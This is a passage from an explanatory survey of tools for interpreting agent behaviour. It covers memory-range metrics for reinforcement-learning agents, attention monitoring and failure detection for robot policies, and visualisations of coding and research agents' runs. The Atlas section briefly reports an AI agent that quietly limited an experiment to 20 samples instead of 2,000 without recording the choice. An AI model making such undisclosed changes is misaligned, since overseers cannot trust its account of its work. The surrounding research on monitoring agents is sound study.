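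A single number per agent is easier to use than a grid when comparing many agents. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) computes one from gradients. A Jacobian matrix, $J_{s,t}$, contains the gradient of every action's score at step $s$ with respect to every channel of the observation at an earlier step $t$. The paper reduces this matrix to one number, its *norm*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a matrix with entries 3, 0, 0 and 4 has a norm of 5.

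In a window of $T$ steps, the weight of an observation is its average influence on all later outputs, and Temporal Range is the average distance from the end of the window, weighted by influence:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \lVert J_{s,t}\rVert, \qquad \hat{\rho}_T = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Using 32-step windows, the researchers trained four kinds of memory network: a GRU, an LSTM, LEM (a recurrent network designed for long sequences) and LinOSS (a state-space model). In CartPole, the current observation is nearly enough to choose an action. A "stateless" version hides part of that observation, and a noisy version also adds random errors. In RepeatFirst, the agent has to recall a value from the start of the episode.

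| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 | 4.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Noisy stateless CartPole | 12.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| RepeatFirst | 17.8 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 21.2 |

(The paper's text also gives about 1 for the GRU and 3 for LEM on CartPole, which does not match these figures.)

The range generally rises when the task hides information, but the type of network matters as much as the task. All four networks did well on CartPole, with average returns of at least 0.91 out of 1, but the longest range was more than six times the shortest. A long range does not imply a good memory. On RepeatFirst, the LSTM had a perfect return with a range of 12.5, while LEM had a return of 0.54 with a range of 17.8.

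These differences weaken one of the paper's suggestions. If an agent's gradients are unavailable, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recommend training a small LEM agent on the same task and measuring its range instead. On CartPole, this would have given a range of 9.9 for a GRU whose own range was 1.9.

### Checking the range by shortening the memory

To test whether the agents needed the history that the gradients highlighted, the researchers rebuilt the hidden state at every step from only the last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 observations and recorded the return. This test is better evidence than a gradient because it measures behaviour.

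The results match the ranges only loosely. On stateless CartPole, LEM and the GRU did best with 8 observations, and the LSTM and LinOSS with 16. But on ordinary CartPole the LSTM did best with a single observation, despite a range of 9.6, and LEM did best with 4. The network may be sensitive to older observations without needing them.

The researchers also used the range of a small LEM network to set the window for a larger one. In a task that requires copying the observation from ten steps earlier, the range was 16.6, which gave a window of 18 observations. The larger network scored 0.979 with that window and 0.561 with its continuous memory. With half the window, it had nine of the eleven observations the task needs and scored 0.052. When the task was to copy from three steps earlier, half the window was seven observations, more than the four needed, and the network still scored 0.838.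 Temporal Range therefore gave a generous upper limit on the window rather than an estimate of the delay.

### Testing the formula on a known delay

Copying tasks provide a simple check on the formula. Suppose an agent always outputs the observation from three steps earlier, and the window has ten steps. If only the last output counts, only the observation at step 7 has any influence, so the range is 3.

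The formula instead averages over all later outputs. The observation at step 1 affects the output at step 4, the one at step 2 affects step 5, and so on up to step 7, which affects step 10. Each observation affects one of the $10-t$ later outputs, so its weight is $1/(10-t)$. Multiplying by the distance $10-t$ gives 1 for each of the seven observations, and the range is

$$\hat{\rho}_{10} = \frac{7}{\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}} \approx 5.3$$

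The result is too high because the formula measures every distance from the end of the window. The observation at step 1 gets a distance of 9, although the output it affected came only three steps later.

The paper's appendix states that the range of such a copier is exactly 3, but the proof sets every output before the last one to zero. The agents in the experiments produce an output at every step, and the measurements include all of these outputs. In the experiments' 32-step windows, the formula gives even a perfect copier a range much longer than its true delay.

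| True delay | Perfect copier | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report the gap between the measured range and the true delay as an error, and suggest that slow-changing parts of LEM and LinOSS lead to overestimates. At a delay of 3, LEM's error is 9.1, but even a model that copied perfectly would have an error of 8.5, so most of LEM's error could come from the range formula.

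The same calculation casts doubt on the lowest figures. If an agent depends on the past in the same way throughout a 32-step window, its range can't be below 7.7, the value for a delay of one step. The GRU's range on CartPole is given as 1.9, so either its sensitivity was concentrated near the end of the window or the calculation differed from the published formula.

The researchers also tried using the largest influence on any later output instead of the average. Most ranges then fell between 15 and 18 regardless of the task, which they attribute to similar peak gradients across tasks. The formula offers a simpler explanation. If each observation has its largest effect one step later, and that effect stays the same throughout the window, every observation gets the same weight, and the range is the average of the distances from 1 to 31, which is 16.

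Measuring each distance from the output that the observation affected, as $s-t$, fixes the problem and gives exactly 3 for the three-step copier. Using only the last output also works, and is the natural choice when explaining a single action. Neither change helps with a stable memory like the one in the corridor, where the gradient almost vanishes even though the light determines the turn.

### Drawing the whole profile

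Even a correctly measured average distance can point to a time step when nothing relevant happened. Suppose a car's decision to brake depends equally on the latest frame, which is one step back, and a road sign it passed 11 steps back. The average distance is $(1+11)/2 = 6$, but an analyst who checked the video six steps before the car braked would find neither the sign nor the latest frame. An agent that depended on a single observation six steps back would have the same average.

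A bar chart with one bar for each past step distinguishes the two cases, because the first agent has two bars and the second has one. The analyst can make the chart by adding up the absolute scores in each column of the grid. Placing it above the grid lets the reader see first which steps mattered and then which sensors.

In practice, the average step at which a network's input had its influence may reveal little. Zhao and colleagues measured the timing of this influence for three kinds of forecasting network on three real datasets, with 24 input steps numbered from 0 to 23. The nine averages all lay between 11.4 and 14.3, and a completely flat profile would give 11.5. Most of the profiles were close to flat, but they had peaks and dips that the averages did not show and that differed between networks and datasets.

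## Following what a robot policy attends to during a task

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) carry no hidden state from step to step. At each *query*, the policy receives the current camera images, the instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs one or more actions. Nothing inside the network passes to the next query. An earlier image can affect a later action only through the world, for example by changing where the arm is, or through actions still waiting from the last query. (Some designs differ. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVA*, mention a model called AVA-VLA that adjusts its attention with a recurrent state.)

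At the T-maze junction, a policy without memory could only guess, unless it had kept to one wall after seeing the light. When the instruction is "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", the robot policy depends on the current image to show whether the stove is already on. A chart of its attention over time therefore shows separate responses to the scene, not a memory of earlier images.

VLAs usually cut each image into square patches. An attention map colours each patch by the weight it receives when the network computes the actions, so there is a new map only when the policy runs. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied four policies on simulated kitchen tasks, with a robot that takes ten actions a second for up to 20 seconds.

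| Policy | Actions carried out per query | Time between maps | Maps in 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA and UniVLA | 1 | 0.1 s | 200 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 0.8 s | 25 |
| π0.5 | 10 of the 50 it predicts | 1.0 s | 20 |

Shifts in π0.5's attention can't be timed to better than a second. Darwish and colleagues interpolate between queries to get a point every 0.2 s, so a plotted line can start to rise before the policy has received the image that caused the rise. Holding each value until the next query avoids this, as it does with sensor readings.

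### Attention inside a chunk of actions

Each action in a chunk has its own attention weights, so showing one query could take several maps. For "put the bowl on the plate", the early actions might attend to the bowl and the later ones to the plate. In a study of how much of a chunk a robot should carry out, Wang and colleagues plotted the weights for π0.5, with a row for each of the 50 actions in a chunk. The rows were nearly identical. GR00T N1.5, which has a different design, showed the same pattern.

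One averaged map per query therefore loses little information, but it can't show which object a particular action in the chunk depended on. Wang and colleagues think this pattern is one reason long chunks fail, because the later actions rely on the same parts of an increasingly outdated image.

The weights between actions vary more. They are high towards the first and last actions of the chunk and drop sharply with distance from them. Wang and colleagues treat the point where this attention stops advancing along the chunk as the limit of reliable prediction, and query the policy again at that point. In a demonstration on a real robot, the estimated limit shortened during grasping and placing and lengthened while the arm travelled. The limit would be a useful extra row on a chart, although there is little evidence that it measures reliability. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks,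 the method beat the best fixed length by at most half a percentage point for π0.5 with 50-action chunks. For GR00T N1.5 the gains were 0.7 to 2.7 points, about as large as the variation between repeated tests.

Here too, the meaning of a high attention weight varies between similar models. The first token of the instruction received unusually high weights in every layer of π0.5. When Wang and colleagues blocked all attention to the instruction, success fell by at most 1.4 points on any group of tasks for the version with 10-action chunks, but by between 11 and 15 points on two of the four groups for the 50-action version. The exact loss is uncertain because one row of the published table seems to have its columns shifted.

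### Turning maps into a line for each object

A video of heat maps is hard to compare with a chart of actions. Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring (OGAM) reduces each map to a few numbers that an analyst can plot against time.

The first step in following a policy's attention is to combine the weights from a query into one map. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages the weights over the network's layers and attention heads, the actions in the chunk and the ten passes that refine those actions. It then subtracts the mean map from 100 reference frames. This removes patches that always receive high weights, but it would also hide an object that the policy always attends to in the same place. Darwish and colleagues instead multiply attention by its gradient, which emphasises the patches that influence the action. Pandey and colleagues' benchmark of recommendation networks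 also favoured this gradient correction.

The next step needs a mask that marks which pixels belong to each object. If patch $p$ has a share $a_p$ of the total attention, and object $o$ covers a fraction $c_{p,o}$ of that patch, the object's share is

$$s_o = \sum_p a_p\,c_{p,o}$$

If three patches receive 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the attention, and a bowl covers all of the first and half of the second, the bowl's share of the attention is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65.

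Here are invented attention shares for a robot told to "put the bowl on the plate", at four queries one second apart. The stove is a distractor.

| Query | Bowl | Plate | Stove | Gripper | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The bowl's line rises and then drops sharply, and the stove's line overtakes it between queries 2 and 3. The analyst should check the arm's path during that second. If the arm had already swung towards the stove while carrying out the actions from query 2, the shift in attention came after the mistake, so it can't have caused it.

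To compare tasks with different objects, OGAM sorts the shares by role. It groups the bowl and plate as "named objects", with combined shares of 0.25, 0.40, 0.16 and 0.09. The stove is the strongest competitor, and the gripper and any remaining objects have their own lines. OGAM then takes the square root of each share so that one large share does not dominate the comparison. The named objects' values become 0.50, 0.63, 0.40 and 0.30, and the stove's become 0.22, 0.22, 0.60 and 0.70.

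For a single episode, a separate line for each object is better than lines grouped by role, which hide shifts of attention within a role. If attention moves from the bowl to the plate, their combined line stays level, even though this is the change an analyst would most want to see in a successful run. The competitor line can also hide a shift from the stove to a bottle.

An object's share of attention also depends on its size in the image. If attention were spread evenly, a stove that filled a fifth of the image would get a share of 0.20. When the gripper moves in front of the bowl, the bowl's visible area shrinks, and its share may fall for that reason alone. Plotting each object's visible area as a faint line beside its share makes both effects easy to see.

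### Detecting failures from the lines

Darwish and colleagues used these lines to stop failing runs early. They reworded ten standard LIBERO instructions in 13 ways each, which gave 130 runs per policy. They then used dynamic time warping to compare each run with one successful run of the same task.

The monitor calculates two scores. The *on-track* score compares the run so far with the best-matching opening part of the successful run, and rises when attention goes to the wrong object. The *completion* score looks for the whole successful sequence within the run so far. The completion score is necessary because warping ignores delays, so a robot that freezes in front of the bowl stays on track indefinitely but never completes the sequence. The monitor ignores the first two seconds, then stops the robot if either score stays outside its normal range for three seconds. It learns that range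 from successful runs only.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median stop | Failures stopped using actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s | 80% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s | 100% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s | 100% |

The last column shows the results of applying the same warping rule to the robot's actions, without attention data. This did as well as or better than OGAM for two policies and worse for the other two, so the attention lines add information only in some cases. The number of failures stopped is weak evidence of the method's value, because every failed run lasted the full 20 seconds. A timer set to 19 seconds would have stopped them all, along with only the slowest successes. The benefit is in stopping failed runs earlier, which saved between 39 and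 72 per cent of their time.

In most of the failures that OGAM did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. A chart of attention shares can't distinguish a good grasp from one that is a centimetre off.

All the tests took place in simulation, with objects in fixed positions and perfect masks from the simulator. Using masks from a segmentation model instead lowered detection by at most five points. When that model also had to track the gripper, it sometimes included the arm in the mask, and detection fell from 87 to 76 per cent for OpenVLA and from 96 to 84 per cent for UniVLA.

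### Attention that moves as the task advances

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tracked attention through longer LIBERO tasks with two goals each. In the stove and moka pot task, attention overlapped mainly with the stove in the first half of the run and with the pot in the second.

The researchers split each run at its midpoint to approximate when the robot moved from one goal to the next. If turning on the stove took only a third of the run, the first half would include some of the work with the pot. Plotting attention to each object continuously over the run, and marking when the stove comes on, would show whether attention shifted before or after that moment. The gripper's position could also explain the shift. The gripper has to be near the stove first and near the pot later, so a policy that always attended to the area around its gripper would produce the same result.

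Shi and colleagues also compared how π0.5 and OpenVLA spread their attention over the region containing the robot and the objects in the task.

| Measure, over the full run | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention in the region | 59% | 63% |
| Strongest patch lies in the region | 96% | 63% |
| Overlap between the top tenth of patches and the region | 0.20 | 0.22 |

OpenVLA concentrates its attention on a few patches, nearly always including one on the robot or an object. π0.5 spreads its attention more widely, and its strongest patch is elsewhere more than a third of the time, but slightly more of its total attention falls inside the region covering the robot and objects. Looking only at the strongest patch would therefore give a misleading picture of π0.5. The overlap figures look low partly because the measure divides the number of patches in both sets by the number in either.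 If the region filled 30 per cent of the image, the score would be only 0.33 even if the top tenth of patches all fell inside it.

Attention can also shift within a single grasp. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *VANE*, measured how much the map changes between consecutive steps. They halve the total change across all patches, then average the result over the network's layers and the passes that refine the action:

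$$\Delta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_p |a_{t,p} - a_{t-1,p}|$$

If the attention on three patches goes from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the change score is 0.3, out of a maximum of 1. In one run, as a robot stacked blocks, the score rose across many of the network's 36 layers when the gripper touched and closed on a block, and again after the grasp. Ji and colleagues present this run as an illustration and did not measure how reliably such peaks mark contact.

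This score is calculated from patches, so it also responds to movement. If all the attention followed a block from one patch to the next, the score would be 1, even though the block's share of attention had not changed. Plotting the score above the object lines would help show whether attention switched to another object or followed one that moved.

Ji and colleagues used the peaks to decide when to adjust a small set of learned inputs while the robot worked. Adjusting only at peaks greatly reduced computation, from 45,824 attempted adjustments to 612, but did not by itself improve the robot's performance. The success rate was 67.3 per cent, against 67.5 per cent for adjusting at every opportunity. It reached 69.0 per cent only when they tested each adjustment on later images before keeping it.

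### The right object for the wrong reason

A policy may attend to the named object because of the instruction, or because it has learned to pick up that object whenever it sees that scene. The attention chart from an ordinary run looks the same in either case.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. On a real robot, the two policies tested went for the original object in 81 and 94 per cent of trials. A simple classifier could recover the new name from the network's internal values, so the name had reached the network. But attention from the word for the new target could remain on the old object.

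An analyst can make the same comparison by running one scene with two instructions and plotting the object lines together. If replacing "bowl" with "bottle" doesn't change the bowl's line, the scene, not the instruction, is determining the policy's attention.

Another test is to occlude parts of the image. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random sets of regions and attribute the resulting change in the predicted action to those regions. They developed this method partly because attention maps often highlight the background. They report that the share of influential regions in the background predicts how well a policy performs in new settings. However, the method uses recorded images and the robot never carries out the altered action, so the results don't show whether the change would have mattered.

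### Replacing an input and letting the robot carry on

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) judged each input by whether the robot still finished its task when that input was replaced. They studied OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks, starting from one successful run of each. Their software divided the run into three to six phases at points where the actions changed markedly. It then moved each boundary to the nearest query to the policy, because replacing an input has no effect between queries. The policy's four inputs are an external camera, a wrist camera, the robot's readings of its own position, and the instruction. A task with five phases therefore has 20 combinations of phase and input, which Kim and Park call *blocks*.

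To test a block, the researchers restarted the task and replaced the block's input during its phase. They replaced images with the average image, position readings with their average, and the instruction with a blank. When the phase ended, the policy received real inputs again, from wherever the arm had ended up. They recorded whether each run succeeded and used Shapley values to divide the credit among the blocks. They sampled 128 random orders, which takes 2,688 runs for 20 blocks.

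In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once from one phase to the next. In tasks that depended on where objects were, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the position readings mattered more later. In tasks that varied the goal, the instruction was important at the start, followed by the wrist camera and the position readings.

Kim and Park checked their rankings by replacing the top one to five blocks together. Their rankings scored 0.81 for the success lost, compared with 0.67 for ranking blocks by the immediate change in the action and 0.28 for a random ranking. Replacing one block at a time scored 0.78, which was not clearly different from the full method. It also needs far fewer runs, so an analyst with limited computing time could start with that method.

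The study covers one policy in simulation. Its phase boundaries stay at the same times in every rerun, so if a missing image delayed the arm by two seconds, the "grasp" phase could begin while the arm was still reaching. Some failures may also occur more because the average image looks strange than because information is missing. Rankings based on grey, blurred or noisy replacements agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82.

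### Why the test can disagree with the map

An attention map describes how the network computed its next actions, while Kim and Park's test measures how the task turned out. In an invented example of how much the two can differ, a robot normally picks up a cup in 95 per cent of attempts, and someone replaces its wrist image during one phase.

| Phase | Attention on the wrist image | Immediate shift in the arm's movement | Success afterwards |
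|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 60% | 3 cm | 94% |
| Grasping | 20% | 0.5 cm | 35% |

During the reach, the arm swerves by 3 cm, but it is still in open space and corrects its path when the image returns. During the grasp, an error of half a centimetre is enough to make the gripper close beside the handle, and the arm cannot try again. The test therefore ranks the grasp above the reach, the opposite of the map's ranking.

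Kim and Park identified 1,046 pairs of blocks in which the earlier and later inputs seemed to compensate for each other in this way. The later input raised success by an average of 2.5 percentage points when the earlier one was present and 8.2 points when it was missing. Some increase in this effect was inevitable because they had chosen the pairs for this property. In a smaller set of such pairs, a later input rescued the task while the arm stayed off its original path in 62.5 per cent of cases, so a chart of the arm's path would have made those runs look like failures.

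An image map also leaves out the joint readings, because they are not part of the image. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that policies rely on these readings when switching from one movement to the next.

A map of attention from actions to image patches does not show the image information that reaches the actions indirectly, through the text tokens. Shi and colleagues blocked OpenVLA's actions from attending to the image in every layer, and the policy still succeeded in 44 per cent of runs on one group of tasks, down from 75.5 per cent. The text tokens had already picked up some of the image information. When the researchers instead removed access to the image at that earlier stage, success fell to zero.

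Kim and Park did not include attention maps in their comparison, so nobody has yet measured how often the two approaches disagree. Their test also treats each camera image as a single input, so it can't measure the effects of the bowl and the stove separately. Researchers can use the object lines to choose which object to hide and when, then rerun the task to see whether hiding it matters. Shi and colleagues have done part of this by hiding objects for entire runs. Painting over the target object cut average success by 76 points for π0.5 and 48 points for OpenVLA. Painting over the robot itself hurt OpenVLA more, cutting its success by 69 points.

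## Drawing the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns, whereas a robot policy sends motor commands at regular intervals. In each turn, the model writes some text and makes one or more tool calls (its actions), such as a search, an edit or a test run. The tools' outputs (its observations) are mostly text too, such as a file's contents or an error message. A turn can take anywhere from a second to several minutes and return anywhere from one line to thousands. The logs are far too long to read in bulk. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) found that 3,973 recorded attempts to fix software bugs averaged 35,664 lines and about three million characters each.

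The model normally receives the transcript so far at every turn, so the log shows much of its memory directly until the run outgrows the model's context. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that keeps its own responses and summaries of its actions but discards old game states. A chart should mark where earlier material is dropped from the model's input. Otherwise a reader may assume that a file opened at step 10 was still there at step 200.

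### Turning commands into categories

An analyst can't give every command its own colour, so they first sort commands into a few categories. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for 4,000 runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each paired with four language models on 500 real bugs. It used three phases (locating the bug, patching the code and validating the patch) and a "general" category for commands such as the final submission.

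The name of a command often doesn't settle its phase. The command "cat" usually displays a file, but it can also write to one. Running a test before the fix helps to locate the bug, while running the same test afterwards checks the fix. Two researchers and a language model labelled the commands independently, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. The resulting rules depend on whether the command acts on a test file and whether the agent has already patched the code:

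- Editing an ordinary file counts as patching.
- Editing a test file, or running a program or test, counts as locating before the first patch and validating after it.
- Reading or searching counts as locating, except that reading a test file after a patch counts as validating.

One wrong label can change later labels, because the rules depend on earlier patches. Suppose an agent writes a script that reproduces a bug, runs it, fixes the code and runs the script again. The table shows the correct labels for this run and two ways the rules could get them wrong.

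| Step | Correct label | Software doesn't recognise the script as a test | Agent makes the fix by running a Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the script | Locate | Patch | Locate |
| 2. Run the script | Locate | Validate | Locate |
| 3. Fix the code | Patch | Patch | Locate |
| 4. Run the script again | Validate | Validate | Locate |

In the first faulty version, the agent seems to patch the code before looking for the bug. In the second, it seems not to fix or test anything. The error carries over into every picture built on the labels. A timeline gets the wrong colours, a graph groups the wrong commands, and a summary of thousands of runs counts validation as missing where it took place. Readers should therefore be able to trace every coloured mark back to the original command.

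Once the events have labels, there are several ways to draw them.

| Picture | What one mark represents | What it makes easy to see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | One turn | Whether a test followed an edit | Links between distant steps |
| Graph | One distinct command, however often it ran | Repetition and backtracking | The order of events |
| Flow diagram | A milestone shared by several runs | Where runs tend to fail | Which run failed where |
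| Tree | A turn or a possible direction | What the agent set aside | Choices the agent never wrote down |

### A timeline of turns

*Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) draws each turn of the coding agent Pi as a small rectangle, in order from left to right. One row shows the whole run. Four more rows repeat it, each highlighting one category of turn, with the other turns in grey. The categories are finding files, reading them, writing to them, and running tests or other programs. Below the rows, a graph shows how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) each turn used, with separate colours for the model's output and tool results.

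The researchers ran Pi ten times on each of two real bugs. Four of the ten runs on the first bug, in a photo application, took a similar approach and changed overlapping parts of the code. In one of these, the agent repeatedly ran tests after edits, while in another it made several edits and never tested them. The timeline also showed that the agent in the first run took several turns to get from its first edit to its first test, but then tested immediately after each edit. Kawamoto and colleagues infer that the agent had to work out how to run a relevant test and then reused the command. They suggest prompting the agent to find this command early.

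Two runs on the second bug both used many tokens. In one, the largest peak came from a long passage of reasoning in which the model kept reconsidering competing fixes. In the other, the peaks came from reading large files. A prompt asking the agent to choose a fix and move on might help in the first case, while in the second the agent needed to read smaller parts of each file.

These cases show that the runs differed, but not whether the differences mattered, because the researchers did not assess whether the fixes worked. They have not yet measured the accuracy of the categories or tested the tool with users. The timeline also shows order but not duration, so a ten-minute test looks the same as a one-second search. When a turn includes several tool calls, the timeline blends their colours, so the reader has to open the log to find out, for example, whether the agent edited a file before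 or after running a test.

### What a graph loses

A graph can shorten a long run by drawing repeated actions once and connecting them with arrows. Here are two invented runs:

- Run A: read, edit, read, test, read
- Run B: read, test, read, edit, read

| Transition | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Read to edit | 1 | 1 |
| Edit to read | 1 | 1 |
| Read to test | 1 | 1 |
| Test to read | 1 | 1 |

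Runs A and B produce the same graph when each category is a node and each transition is an arrow, even though only run A tested its edit. Run B made its edit after its only test, so it ended with untested code. Each run consists of two loops that start and end at "read", one through "edit" and one through "test". The runs differ only in the order of these loops, which doesn't change how many times each transition occurs. The same thing can happen in any run that keeps returning to one category.

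Numbering the arrows distinguishes the two runs, because the arrow from "edit" to "read" starts at step 2 in run A and at step 4 in run B. Liu and colleagues number their arrows this way. Their phase rules also distinguish the runs, by classifying the test in run A as validation because it follows an edit, and the test in run B as locating the bug.

A Graphectory is a graph of an agent's run, with a node for each distinct command and its arguments. A repeated command is drawn as an arrow back to its existing node, which makes loops easy to spot. A short code lists the phases in order, with the number of steps in a phase if there is more than one. In one case, SWE-agent fixed the same bug with two different models and produced almost the same patch. The first run was L5 P5 L P V, which means five locating steps, five patching steps, one more locating step, one more patching step and one validation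 step. The second was L6 P. Both runs succeeded, so the outcome alone did not show that the agent had submitted its patch without running a test in the second. In the first, it had wasted effort by editing a file line by line and repeating an edit that had already failed.

Graphectory Viewer implements this method as a web page. Clicking a node opens its reasoning, command and output, and a command that served two purposes gets two colours. Across the 3,973 runs, the graphs averaged 35 nodes and 50 arrows. A second view is a flow diagram that totals the phase changes across many runs.

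Jyu and colleagues compared the viewer with SWE-agent's text-based viewer in a test with five people. Participants had ten minutes with each tool to search 25 runs for five things, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a tool output longer than 20,000 characters. They gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with the text viewer and 21 out of 25 with the graphs. Everyone used the text viewer first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The tasks also suited the graphs, which merge repeated commands and show the length of the model's reasoning by the size of an arrowhead. The study did not test whether people could work out why a repair failed, which is much harder than finding a long output.

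Liu and colleagues also used the phases to monitor SWE-agent while it worked. Their software warned the agent when it seemed stuck and blocked it from submitting a patch without validation. They tested it on 86 cases in which repeated runs had shown such problems. The problems disappeared in 94.1 per cent of the new runs, and the rate of successful repairs rose by an average of 11.9 per cent. The repair rate is the better evidence, because the warnings directly targeted the problems counted in the first figure.

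### Lining up runs by milestones

The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Such runs are difficult to compare step by step because they may use different tools to reach the same point, and dynamic time warping is hard to apply to tool calls. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead aligns runs by *information nodes*, which are milestones in what the agent has found out or produced, such as "found the exchange rate".

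InconLens is designed for systems in which one model, the orchestrator, gives instructions to several specialised agents. The software converts each of the orchestrator's messages into a vector that represents its meaning. It starts a new segment where two consecutive messages differ by more than a set threshold. A language model summarises each segment, and the software merges similar summaries into a list of proposed milestones. The developer then edits, splits or deletes these milestones.

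A flow diagram connects the milestones from left to right. Thicker links represent more runs. Green links mark success, red links mark failure, and orange links mark recovery after an initial failure. Selecting a link opens a row of coloured blocks for each run, showing which agent acted when.

One developer, who had helped design InconLens, used it to examine five runs of Microsoft's Magentic-One. The task was to rebalance an investment portfolio, which required reading local files, finding share prices and an exchange rate, and writing a program to calculate the trades. All five runs failed, but at different milestones. In some, the orchestrator kept sending the web-browsing agent back to the same sites, where it eventually faced a test designed to block automated visitors. Other runs got further by switching to a script that fetched the prices. The developer proposed that the orchestrator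 should detect repeated visits and change its approach sooner.

The separate rows show which runs shared a problem, which the flow diagram alone could not. If two runs fail to find a share price and two fail to find the exchange rate, the diagram's links look the same whether those are the same two runs or four different ones. The milestones add another labelling step, because a language model judges whether each run completed them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the model can make mistakes, and that runs with very different approaches may have few milestones in common.

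Five other specialists then did five set tasks with the same portfolio example, in sessions of about 70 minutes. They rated the mental demand 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said the tool saved time. The study had no comparison tool and relied on ratings and interviews, so it doesn't show that the tool helped them diagnose failures faster or more accurately.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) links a tool's output to any later call that uses it, mainly by matching file names, identifiers and web addresses. If an agent creates a file at step 3 and uses it at step 40, the two steps appear connected, which a timeline would not show. The software can also join several runs into one graph by grouping similar calls. Wu and colleagues demonstrate it on scientific tasks. As a first step towards measuring its accuracy, they have marked 234 correct links in ten runs by hand.

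### A tree of pursued and abandoned directions

A research agent may work for hours and choose among many possible directions. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws such a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node on the agent's path is a turn, and the branches show directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Clicking a node shows what the agent did, the reason it recorded, and the papers, hypotheses or experiments it used or produced. The user can also trace a finding back to the decision behind it.

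Fourteen researchers each supplied two research questions, and the agent worked on each question for an average of 84 minutes. A typical run produced 170 items, mostly papers, and listed 22 deferred and 6 ruled-out options. Each participant reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer. Both contained the full transcript, including the abandoned directions.

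The median rating for how well participants could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window, on a seven-point scale. Median workload was lower with Atlas, at 8.8 out of 20 compared with 12.0. Eight participants treated the abandoned branches as a list of ideas to return to. Three found it easier to keep their place in the chat window, and two of them said this was because they were still learning Atlas.

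All these results are the participants' own ratings. The study did not check whether they had understood the decisions correctly, and a tidy tree could make people feel better informed than they are. The tree also depends on what the agent wrote down. One of 12 researchers interviewed earlier described finding by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. If an agent makes such a choice without mentioning it, the tree has no branch for the alternative.

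### Behaviour profiles and how far to trust them

Gao and colleagues reduce a run to a profile, the share of its behaviour in each category. Their system, Act-ONOMY, sorts behaviour into 10 broad actions, such as planning and executing, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. They developed these from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. To build a profile, a language model picks out passages from the agent's reasoning and tool calls, labels each at all three levels, and keeps the quotation as evidence. The model can consult a library of ambiguous cases that people have already resolved.

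The researchers checked the labels with kappa, a measure that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Level | People with each other | People with models | Three models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
| 120 fine categories | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

The broad labels are fairly reliable. At the finest level, the models agreed with each other much more than people did with each other or with the models. The models may share labelling habits that people don't, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. However, the columns cover different passages, and the last one includes only passages that all three models had picked out, so it leaves out disagreement about which passages to label.

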